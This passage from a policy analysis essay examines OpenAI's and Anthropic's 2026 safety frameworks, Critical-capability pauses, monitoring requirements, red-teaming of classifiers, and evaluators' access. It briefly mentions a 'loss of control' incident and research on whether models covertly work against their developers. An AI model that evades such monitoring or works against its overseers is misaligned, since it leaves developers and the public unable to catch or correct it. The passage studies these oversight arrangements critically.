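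### Astra and the Critical level

If a model has Critical cyber capability, OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the framework, which Axios'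 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described as rewriting a document that mostly dates to 2023. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level and released it in September. By early December it had apparently not published the new framework.

OpenAI can argue that it kept to its own rule. The August posts set out stricter isolation of workloads, more separation from the internet and wider monitoring, which could count as the missing specification. The company also stopped work that fell short. But it was writing the requirements while deciding what Astra was allowed to do. Without a revised framework, outsiders have to piece together the Critical standard from blog posts.

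Some of OpenAI's new requirements depend only on a model's capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring of every use with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. A rule that governed only release would not have required any of this for the research model in the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI never intended to sell.

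OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, goes further by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. It wrote that the advisory group "may" review these decisions, which leaves unclear when it must.

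### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that version 3 abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

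Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticisms with examples of costly caution, including the delay of Mythos and aggressive filtering of biology requests. These are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds back by choice, but they don't replace the pledge, which was meant to commit the company before it knew how much a pause would cost.

Anthropic now makes its case in Risk Reports. *Risk Report* (2026), from August, breaks the argument about misaligned models into claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It covers both public and unreleased models. The policy provides for outside reviewers, and thezvi reports that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

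Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fifth version in less than five months. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it judged to be below that threshold. Experience with new models is a good reason to revise a threshold, and a revision can make it clearer or stricter. But Anthropic was presumably already testing Mythos 5 in May, and a threshold revised after the first results come in can end up fitted to them, just as a safeguard can end up fitted to its test.

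In February 2026, Anthropic also set itself the goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison between an automated red-teaming system and the bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. If the comparison is sound, Anthropic can now do in-house the testing that used to take hundreds of people. But it set the goal and judged the result itself. It can also train its classifiers on whatever the automated system finds, so bounties would still be needed to check for overfitting.

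Google's framework also relies on its assessors' judgment, and they need both an estimate of capability and evidence about safeguards.

### What the law adds

GovAI points out that company frameworks became a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The laws therefore leave much of the detail to developers. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* both as the document that California requires on managing catastrophic risks and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

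In that document, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of capability for each of three risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. If the residual risk is unacceptable, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added enough mitigations. When it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a new threshold, it treated the model as if it had. It records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. Like the Preparedness Framework, the document doesn't give a number for "acceptable".

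The legal document defines harm much more broadly than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the legal document covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the document's tiers hardly differ from the company's existing levels. Tier 3 for cyber offence and biological weapons repeats the Critical definition almost word for word, and Tier 2 closely follows High. A model might therefore contribute to an incident that the law counts as catastrophic without reaching Tier 2.

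OpenAI applies the document to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Calvin makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which he says wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployments. The July incidents happened during internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

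OpenAI documents its assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report, which California calls a transparency report, and publishes details in system cards. For its most capable models under EU rules, it decides every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, the model is similarly safe or safer under the Code's terms, or OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI writes that it "may" consult outside evaluators.

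### Who has tested the unguarded model?

Critics object that the company that wants to sell the model also sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Companies reply that they now publish more and that outsiders do more of the testing. The strength of this reply depends on which version of the model outsiders can use. Anyone with an account can attack the finished product, but checking the capability result requires a version with the safeguards removed. Whether the developer has to prove anything about its safeguards depends on that capability result.

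| Outsider | What they could test or see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Public products, with safeguards | Its own results, with some attacks held back |
| Bounty participants | Guarded products | Little or nothing without permission |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models with cyber classifiers off; for Anthropic, versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected | Its own cyber results |
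| CAISI | For Anthropic, the same range of versions | Anthropic relayed its view of Fable 5's safeguards without scores |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's risk teams | Its own assessments, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited reviews | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training checkpoints, some unreleased | Two reports, with redactions |

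METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced it on 15 October. A month earlier, companies had pledged in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Six METR researchers received company laptops and office space, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

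In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's programme began on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

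The publication terms are also tighter. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. thezvi considers the four assessors good choices but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise.

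These teams mostly study whether models work against their developers and whether monitoring would catch it. Their access to training records and unreleased models is an advance, and could have exposed the warning signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach. That access is less useful for checking whether a model has crossed a misuse threshold. The UK institute has done much of this checking in cybersecurity by publishing results with classifiers switched off, although a model without classifiers may still have its refusal training. In biology, the public depends much more on the developer. Anthropic bases its judgment that its models remain below CB-2 on exercises it designed, and SecureBio, its biosecurity evaluator, needs approval to publish.

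Outside evaluators can't stop a release either. METR can publish its criticism, but Anthropic can still release the model. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does.

Both companies have since proposed broader rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers adopt and how they test them. Hours after Amodei presented his proposals, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies should have to prove their safeguards sufficient each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of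 text. Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because it doesn't depend on whether a model refuses requests in conversation. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures, which come from internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
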